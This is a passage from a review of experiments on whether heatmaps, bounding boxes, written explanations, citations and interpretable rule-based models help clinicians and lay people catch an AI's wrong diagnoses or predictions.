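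The surgeons also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the four examples Jin and colleagues published, the heatmaps for the two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1, and those for the two wrong predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. A surgeon who accepted predictions with convincing heatmaps and rejected the rest would have been wrong on two of the four. The examples were not a random sample, and the team questions the true grade of the tumour whose heatmap scored 6.7. Still, they illustrate Jin and colleagues' explanation that the effect was small because the coloured regions gave no clinical reasons that could help a surgeon recognise a mistake.

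Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used the opposite order. Their 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 were students. Each reviewed three examinations of parts of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first decided whether an image showed an injury or other abnormality. Then they saw a heatmap without the model's diagnosis and answered again. Finally, they saw the diagnosis and the model's percentage confidence.

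The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It classified one examination with an abnormality as having none, with 99.3% confidence.

| Examinations | Correct, unaided | Correct after heatmap | Correct after heatmap and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
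| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

No arm of the experiment showed the diagnosis alone, so the last column reflects the heatmap and the diagnosis together. The middle column shows the effect of a heatmap without a diagnosis, which is not how a hospital would normally use one. When the model was right, the heatmap made no difference and the diagnosis helped. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell a little after the heatmap and by less after the diagnosis, but the overall change was not statistically significant.

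On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after reviewers saw the heatmap. The drop was largest among students, from 63.3% to 50.7%. Some of them had seen a real abnormality and then changed their minds, possibly because the heatmap highlighted somewhere else and they took the lack of colour over the injury as evidence against it.

Rainey and colleagues split their results by whether the model was right and by whether there was an abnormality, but not by both together, so the heatmap's effect on false positives is unknown. The low scores are also a reason for caution, since unaided participants were right 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question, hardly better than guessing. Forty of them took part on a mobile phone and three on a diagnostic workstation.

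In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing any AI feedback. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests that this order matters. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. That study did include predictions without explanations, and clinicians performed best with those.

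### False positives and false negatives

Heatmaps might help reviewers catch false positives but do little for false negatives, because a model that misses a disease usually has nothing to highlight. They might also make false positives more convincing, since a coloured patch on healthy tissue can look like a finding.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms, with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high (over-diagnosis) and four too low (under-diagnosis). Six of the eight were wrong by one category and the other two by two categories. The researchers had chosen all the suggestions themselves, but told the radiologists that they came from a real AI.

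The experiment had seven groups. One saw only the suggestions. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The other four had all of this, and three of them first watched a video that was positive, negative or mixed about medical AI.

Across the groups, the radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic error between the groups with and without explanations. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the feature chart for longer than two seconds in only 9%.

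However, the comparison was not very sensitive. The groups averaged about 13 radiologists, which gives roughly 100 readings with a wrong suggestion per group. Even if those readings were independent, a heatmap could have changed the share of correct answers by 10 points without producing a significant result.

The way the researchers counted errors may also have hidden differences. When they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories, yet 36% of all decisions were wrong by at least one category. The averages can only be that small if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. If the researchers compared the heatmap groups in the same way, a group that made many mistakes in both directions could have looked as good as one that made hardly any.

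The radiologists resisted over-diagnosis somewhat better than under-diagnosis, but a single breast may explain the difference. Their own category was too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high. There were only four suggestions of each kind, and on one breast the radiologists generally did not follow the suggestion to score higher. If none of them followed it there, they must have followed the other three about 77% of the time, which is close to the rate for suggestions that were too low. The percentages also pool all seven groups, so they don't show whether heatmaps helped more with one direction of error than the other.

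A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heatmaps by hand, colouring the area most likely to look diseased in red and areas unlikely to contain cancer in green. The experiment therefore tests how radiologists respond to a plausible heatmap beside a wrong suggestion. It cannot test whether a faithful heatmap would have revealed a model's reasoning, because the suggestion had no such reasoning behind it.

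Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, reported the two kinds of error separately. Their study used a box around the suspicious region instead of a heatmap. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, the X-rays came with a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" from a supposed AI, which was wrong in the same 12 cases each time. It missed four cancers and flagged eight patients who had none.

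The table covers only those 12 X-rays and leaves out one of the sessions without a box.

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present, AI "normal": radiologist misses it | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| No cancer, AI "abnormal": radiologist orders a scan | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made fewer mistakes of both kinds with the box, but only the drop in missed cancers was statistically significant (p = 0.04, against 0.19 for unnecessary scans). The clearest evidence that boxes help with wrong advice therefore comes from the four X-rays with missed cancers. That is strange, because the box appeared only when the verdict was "abnormal", so those four X-rays never had one.

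Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images, which left them more attention for those marked "normal". The radiologists may also have simply become better at the task, because the session with boxes always came last, when they were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% also amounts to only two or three readings. The team excluded one of the six radiologists, who had not fully believed the cover story, and the other five together made only 20 readings of the missed cancers in each session.

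The results don't establish one of the paper's key points, that false positives also decreased with the box. In the session missing from the table, radiologists saw no box but were told that the AI's verdict would not stay in the patient's record, and they ordered unnecessary scans at the same rate as with the box, 80.5%.

A larger experiment, by a team at Johns Hopkins University and other American institutions, suggests that a box may make a false positive more persuasive. In 2022, the team showed eight chest X-rays to each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. A fictional AI tool gave correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can compare the two kinds of explanation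 but cannot show whether either was better than none.

Physicians with boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time when the advice was right, compared with 85.3% for those with example images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called this "reliance without verification".

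Two of the X-rays show how physicians handled each kind of error. One was normal, but the wrong advice reported pneumonia. Of the 28 physicians who saw this false positive with a box, 6 correctly called the X-ray normal, after spending an average of 16 seconds on the advice. With an example image, 11 of 28 did so, after 30 seconds. The other X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and the wrong advice called it normal. Physicians did about equally badly with either explanation, with 5 of 23 correct when shown a box and 5 of 25 when shown an example image.

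The pattern fits the worry that marking a region discourages people from checking further. But it rests on one X-ray for each kind of error, and a gap between 6 and 11 out of 28 could easily arise by chance. In the other six cases, the advice named the wrong condition, such as pneumonia instead of a collapsed lung, so it was both a false positive and a false negative.

### Where accuracy improved

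Some researchers report that AI with heatmaps made clinicians more accurate. For *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked four radiologists to judge whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant. All the lesions were in BI-RADS category 4, and later biopsies had shown which were malignant. The heatmap method covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the model's prediction changes.

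The radiologists were right 75.0% of the time on their own, 75.3% after seeing the heatmap, and 77.8% once they had also seen the model's prediction and its certainty. The last gain was statistically significant, and it is more impressive than it looks because the model itself was right on only about 73% of the lesions (sensitivity 76%, specificity 70%). Following it on every lesion would have made the radiologists less accurate, so they must have been somewhat selective about when to change their minds. The neurosurgeons' improvement, by comparison, only brought them level with a model that had outperformed them.

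The heatmap probably didn't make the radiologists selective. With only the heatmap, their accuracy stayed almost the same, and 55% of the changes they made were wrong. All four said that the prediction and its certainty affected whether they changed an answer. They also said that a certainty of 70 to 80% could persuade them if the heatmap looked plausible, so the heatmap may have helped when combined with the prediction and certainty. The study had no arm with the prediction and certainty but no heatmap, which would have settled this.

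The gain is also small, at five or six more lesions out of 200 for each radiologist. When the radiologists repeated the unaided task after six weeks, their two sets of answers showed only fair to moderate agreement, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.60 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Readers this inconsistent will change some answers on a third look regardless of what they are shown. Jungmann and colleagues did not report separately how the radiologists did when the model was wrong, so the rate at which they caught its errors may have risen or fallen.

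Novak et al. (2026) tested qER, a commercial program that looks for bleeding and other critical abnormalities on head CT scans and marks where it finds them. Thirty readers from four British hospital trusts, including radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers, judged 150 scans unaided, then judged them again with the program at least two weeks later. With the program, their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Because readers never saw the program's verdict without its markings, the study can't show whether the markings made false positives easier or harder to reject.

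*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time.

According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with unaided reading. A clinician who was right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time with such advice. This result covers only correct advice, and because the comparison is with no advice, plain predictions might have produced most or all of the same gain. The reported advantage of annotations over plain predictions is that clinicians rated them more useful,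 by 0.12 on the rating scale.

In the trial, clinicians also lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, perhaps partly because they had four times as many opportunities to reject correct advice. Annotations could therefore improve overall accuracy without helping clinicians catch errors. Showing that they help catch errors would require comparing plain and annotated predictions on the scans where the AI was wrong.

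## When the explanation itself is right or wrong

Most of these experiments compared decisions made with and without heatmaps. But some heatmaps mark the disease and others mark healthy tissue, and averaging over both can hide a benefit from one and a harm from the other. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had radiologists grade every explanation in advance to separate the good ones from the bad. The study also tested explanations in words and advice with no explanation.

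### Eighty X-rays and four displays

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, each shown with some background on the patient and one finding from the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays.

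Participants saw the X-rays in four randomly ordered blocks of 20. One block showed only the AI's finding for each X-ray, one added a heatmap, one added a written explanation, and one added both. Participants believed each block's findings came from a different AI, but the same network had produced them all.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. The text came from a language model that Kayser and colleagues had trained on sentences from radiology reports. This model received the image and the network's answer, then generated the kind of sentence a radiologist might write to support that answer, even when the answer was wrong.

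The AI always reported a finding, so all its errors were false positives, and a participant caught one by answering "not present". Accuracy on the wrong advice is therefore the error-detection rate. The experiment cannot show whether explanations help with diseases that a model misses. It has about 510 readings of wrong advice for each display, far more than most heatmap experiments, but those readings cover only 24 different X-rays.

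### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Three experienced radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 7. When the AI was right, they rated how correctly the heatmap or text explained the finding. When it was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to signs relevant to the reported finding. For example, if the AI reported pneumonia in a patient whose lung had partly collapsed, a heatmap over the shadow in the lung would score well, because a shadow is relevant to pneumonia even though this one has another cause. A heatmap over the shoulder would score badly. These ratings measure explanation correctness, not faithfulness, because the radiologists did not judge whether the network had used the signs the explanation pointed to.

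Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations. The table has one of their cases for each.

| AI's finding | Explanation | Their name for it | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | The AI reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung | More participants caught the error than with the finding alone |
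| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | The AI reported alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs | The explanations led participants to agree with the AI |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | The AI reported aspiration, the inhaling of food or fluid | Participants did worse than with the finding alone |
| Right | More correct | Convincing | The AI reported pneumonia | Participants did well, especially with text |

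Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Differences appeared only when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was good.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw text explanations were correct 6.2 percentage points less often than those who saw heatmaps, and 7.3 points less often than those who saw both. Text was therefore the worst of the three for catching errors, but these comparisons don't show that heatmaps were better than no explanation. The clearest harm compared with no explanation came from text in the misleading combination, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI.

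Text had the opposite effect when the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor. Participants did 6.6 points better with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points better than with both together. In both situations, participants were more willing to agree with the AI when they saw text. They accepted 67.3% of its findings with text, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other displays. The extra agreement let more errors through, but it did not significantly lower overall accuracy because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

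The quality of the explanation mattered more with heatmaps. When a wrong answer had a good explanation or a right answer had a poor one, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps. It fell by 3.9 points with heatmap and text together, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). When the explanation's quality matched the correctness of the advice, participants who saw both heatmap and text did 6.3 points better than with no explanation, 4.5 points better than with heatmaps alone and 7.1 points better than with text alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Kayser and colleagues put the gain from seeing both at 4.3 points.

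Some of these effects lost significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of seeing both explanations when their quality matched the advice remained significant. A hospital could not get only that benefit, because nobody knows in advance which explanations match. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often they match. Kayser and colleagues picked the 80 X-rays from 160 to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so with a more typical mix, the overall result might have been better or worse than no difference.

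The ratings were also tied to particular X-rays, because good and bad explanations weren't assigned at random. A wrong answer with a good explanation probably comes from an X-ray with a real abnormality that resembles the reported one, and such an X-ray is hard to judge with any display. The advice-only condition reduces this problem because it included the same 80 X-rays.

### What the participants preferred

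Participants ranked text best of the four displays, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by text and heatmaps together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps alone (3.11). They guessed that the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. The radiologists had generally rated the heatmaps as more correct than the text.

Explanations also slowed participants down, from 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the finding alone to 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They spent no longer when the explanation was poor, so its flaws did not seem to make them look more carefully at the image.

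The 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) showed a similar preference, rating a box around the suspicious region plus a written report above the other explanations. Across all the explanations tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### Why a good explanation can do harm

Most of these results fit a simple account in which readers treat the quality of an explanation as evidence of whether the answer is right. This helps them only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations. In the invented example below, a model is right on 70 of 100 cases, and a reader accepts an answer whenever its explanation looks plausible.

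| | Explanations usually look wrong when the answer is wrong | Explanations nearly always look plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a plausible explanation (of 70) | 56 | 67 |
| Wrong answers with a plausible explanation (of 30) | 6 | 27 |
| Errors caught (of 30) | 24 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 70 |

In the first column, the reader catches most of the errors but misses the six with plausible explanations, having no reason to doubt them. In the second column, the reader does no better than someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

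On this account, making explanations more correct could make errors harder to catch. If a better text generator always mentioned real features of the image, even in support of a wrong diagnosis, the reader's results would shift from those in the first column towards those in the second.

Participants' ratings give some support to the idea that bad heatmaps serve as a warning. When participants correctly rejected the AI's finding, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern, perhaps because a fluent sentence sounds much the same whether or not it describes the right disease. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, also suggests that explanations can serve as a warning. After a wrong prediction, participants' confidence fell by 0.154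 with explanations and 0.056 without, but the standard errors were large.

### Bad reasons for right answers

*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), a study of doctors reading heart tracings, calls the risk that explanations cause new errors the "white-box paradox". *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to plausible explanations that persuade people to follow wrong advice. The 2024 study also tested the reverse problem, in which a bad explanation leads someone to reject correct advice.

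In one study, 22 master's students received 19 logic puzzles, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, but on 6 of those its explanation was irrelevant. In one puzzle, the students had to find the word that did not belong. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers", but said that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when the right answer came with a bad explanation, and the effect was larger among weaker students. But each puzzle had only one kind of explanation, so the puzzles with bad explanations may have been harder.

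The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and Cabitza and colleagues take this as evidence that the students had not noticed the bad ones. But a student who accepted the reasoning about colours would still have chosen "flowers" and been right. Some students may instead have noticed that the reasoning was bad, rejected the correct answer along with it and felt confident in their own. This kind of underreliance would match the confusing combination in the X-ray experiment.

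*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar experiments. In one, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In the other, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), incorrect explanations of architectural styles lowered participants' accuracy during the task and later, when they worked without the AI. Baer and colleagues point out that people can often spot a false explanation of a bird or a building themselves, but that this is harder with unfamiliar data.

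Their own experiment removed that advantage and varied how faithful the explanations were. They asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's answers from highlighted stretches of a graph. The highlights overlapped with the part the AI had used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted the answers less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. People given faulty explanations therefore had little sense of how much they could rely on them.

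### Good reasons for wrong answers

Citations provide the clearest later example of a plausible explanation doing harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

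Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating them saw a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. Apparent support was therefore a useful sign, but it failed when the model was wrong.

| Situation | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, model right: adopted the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
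| Physician right at first, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

This is close to the first column of the invented example, where the sign works well on average and the remaining errors are the persuasive ones. However, the second row includes only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have seen support in a passage because the answer had already convinced them. Chanda and colleagues did not include a condition without citations.

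Xu, Hu and colleagues came closer to repeating the comparison between text and heatmaps in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). This is the same experiment on the order of advice and judgement that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with advice from a model that was right on 10 of 12 images. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or text from the language model GPT-4V, which had to justify the prediction whether it was right or wrong.

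| Display | Change in accuracy, advice right | Change in accuracy, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

When the advice was wrong, lay people did 5.8 points worse with text than with heatmaps, close to the 6.2-point gap among the clinicians reading X-rays. They did no better with heatmaps than with the prediction alone. As in the X-ray experiment, they also followed right advice more readily when it came with low-quality text than with low-quality heatmaps. The text rarely described signs that were not in the image. In one case, the model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the text pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Unusual moles can be lopsided too, so a lay reader could check the image, find the description plausible and accept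 the wrong diagnosis.

The 153 primary care physicians in the same project had a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted it. But only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right without help, so their accuracy could not fall much, and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change it. Better evidence of resistance is that a larger share of the 320 medical students who did the same task than of the physicians were right only when the AI was. Even among physicians, that share was 19 points higher with text when the advice came before their own judgement.

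Written explanations do not always make people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that participants overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

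The most favourable result for text explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (p = 0.04). They also did 9.7% better than those who saw a list comparing possible diagnoses. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, suggests that the steps make the AI's assumptions visible. A radiologist might then find a false step even when the conclusion sounds reasonable, which is harder with a single sentence written to support an answer. But these gains are in overall accuracy, so the radiologists may not have rejected more of the model's wrong diagnoses.

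## Experiments with rules and decision trees

A rule or a path through a decision tree is easier to check than a written explanation, which can sound plausible whatever the model has done. It gives the measurements and cut-offs behind an answer, which a doctor can compare with the patient's record. If the model itself is a short rule list or a small tree, these are also the reasons it used. Even then, people may not catch more of its errors.

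### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when health or liberty is at stake, developers should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. A perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce in readable form everything the black box computes, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in places.

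An explanation that always matches the black box's predictions can still give the wrong reason, like the surrogate tree that used white cells instead of CRP. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release, using age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could reproduce the model's predictions with a rule about race, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

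The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and repairing the data. Another example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates:

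- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin therefore considers a ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) words the ban so that the burden of proof falls on whoever deploys the black box.

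The claim about faithfulness is nearly true by definition. Rudin also predicts that with a readable model, a judge could see that the risk score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and developers would find flaws in their models and data that they could not see before. These predictions are about what people will notice, so only experiments can test them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that experiments with people have had "sometimes nonintuitive results".

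Rudin also argues that the short rule list reduces data-entry errors because it needs less information, even if nobody checks it. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

### How the size of a tree affects its readers

People can misread a model even when they can see all of it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand the output of three kinds of model: a decision tree drawn as a diagram; a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability; and a small neural network. Participants worked through one case, then predicted the output after a small change to the inputs. The table covers the 930 who passed an attention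 check and said they had tried. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns.

| Model | First case right | Changed case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People read the trees best, but more than one in five still answered incorrectly, even though the tree represented the model completely and faithfully. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If everyone who could not follow the tree guessed, only about 54% could follow it.

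Slack and colleagues found that participants took longer and made more mistakes when the path through the decision tree was longer. They measured length by counting the steps a computer takes to run the tree, about three for each question. A path with five questions took 17 steps, and one with ten took 32.

This experiment used meaningless letters as inputs, so a doctor who knows what a CRP of 80 implies may do better. Software can also trace the path for the reader. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a project on explanations for people without technical training, some participants found even a tree with two features and two layers too much to show at first, and some wanted their own position in it highlighted. Highlighting saves the reader from tracing the path, but the reader still has to check each condition against the record and notice anything relevant that is not on the path.

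Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules. They asked participants to choose medicines or meals for aliens, so that prior knowledge would not affect the answers. Participants took about a second longer for each extra rule and about six seconds longer for each newly defined term. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy. However, the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. People in a hurry might not take the extra time, and might make more mistakes as a result.

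In one task, participants checked whether a recommended drug followed from the rules. This check would expose a surrogate tree whose path contradicts the black box's advice, but not advice that follows correctly from a bad rule or from a good rule applied to an unusual patient.

Long explanations may also make people less critical. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which very detailed explanations from clinical decision support increased trust but led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

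Developers can limit the size of a model while building it. Rudin describes algorithms that search for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

where λ is the price of a condition. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if it removes errors on at least 1% of the training cases. Methods that grow a tree one question at a time have no such guarantee, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. But an algorithm that keeps only what improves average accuracy will tend to leave out facts that matter in just a few cases, and those may be the cases a reviewer most needs to catch.

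### When a readable model hid its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how the model works. Across four experiments, they asked 3,800 lay people to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

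In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predicted price. For half of each group, the model used two features, and for the other half it used eight. These four groups saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed. A fifth group had no model. For each flat, participants with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

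People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting their model's prices.

The researchers also included flats that the model was bound to overprice. One was a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, and the model did not adjust for how unusual they were in a one-bedroom flat. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people with the black box did. On a less extreme flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price. People with no model estimated that flat's price more accurately than people with either version.

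The later experiments varied the procedure. The table shows how people who could read the model handled the flat with three bathrooms, compared with people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | With the readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's price, see it, then estimate | Corrected the mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Corrected it less |
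| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate every price before meeting the model, then revise | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | See the model's price, then estimate | Corrected it less |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a note that the flat is unusual | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself, and that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price stuck to that number. In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's price, but those who saw the weights still did worse, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation. A warning about the unusual flat helped people whether or not they saw the weights, and it removed the gap between the two groups. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people from the flat.

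The third experiment is harder to interpret. Making their own estimates first may have led people to notice the odd layout, but the researchers had also dropped the guess and shortened the training. Dropping the guess did not remove the effect in the fourth experiment, so the early estimates are the more likely reason.

These results come from a few unusual flats, all of which the model overpriced for the same reason. Participants also gave prices instead of accepting or rejecting the model's answer, so the experiments don't yield an error-detection rate. But they do isolate the effect of being able to read a model, which was harmful for this kind of mistake.

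The researchers could easily see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual flats around this flaw. But the same weights distracted other people from noticing the model's wrong answer about a particular flat.

### From a linear model to a tree

A decision tree could fail in the same way. It might also use the number of bathrooms but not bedrooms, and a reader busy checking its path could overlook the flat's odd layout. A person who can read either model can see how it reached its price, but not whether the flat resembles the ones it was trained on.

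There are also reasons to expect trees to do better. The eight-feature linear model shows eight weights for every flat, while a tree's path shows only the few questions that decided the prediction for that flat, so it may distract people less. Reading a path also requires no arithmetic, which may be why participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment read trees more accurately than logistic regressions. A path that includes "more than two bathrooms" might also draw attention to the strange feature.

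A decision tree would also make different mistakes. The linear model adds $350,000 for every additional bathroom, without limit. A tree usually gives a flat the average price of the training flats at the end of the same branch, so its prediction can't exceed the highest price in the training data. It would still overprice the small flat if the training flats on that branch were spacious family homes, but the error might be smaller and harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with decision trees, rule lists or expert users might produce different results.

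A model could also show readers when a rule may not apply. *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets* (Valente, Paredes and Henriques, 2021) proposes a set of short clinical rules and separately estimates, for each patient, how likely each rule is to be right. In its hypothetical example, two rules predict that an 86-year-old man who has had a stroke will die, with estimates of 66% and 95%, and two predict that he will survive, with estimates of 42% and 54%. An unweighted vote is tied, but weighting the rules by these estimates gives a score of 63% for death.

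On public heart disease data, the model's AUROC was 0.84 with fixed weights and 0.89 with this weighting, so its predictions improved. A doctor might also catch more errors by seeing that a rule has only a 42% chance of being right for this patient, but AUROC doesn't measure that.

### Rules beside wrong advice

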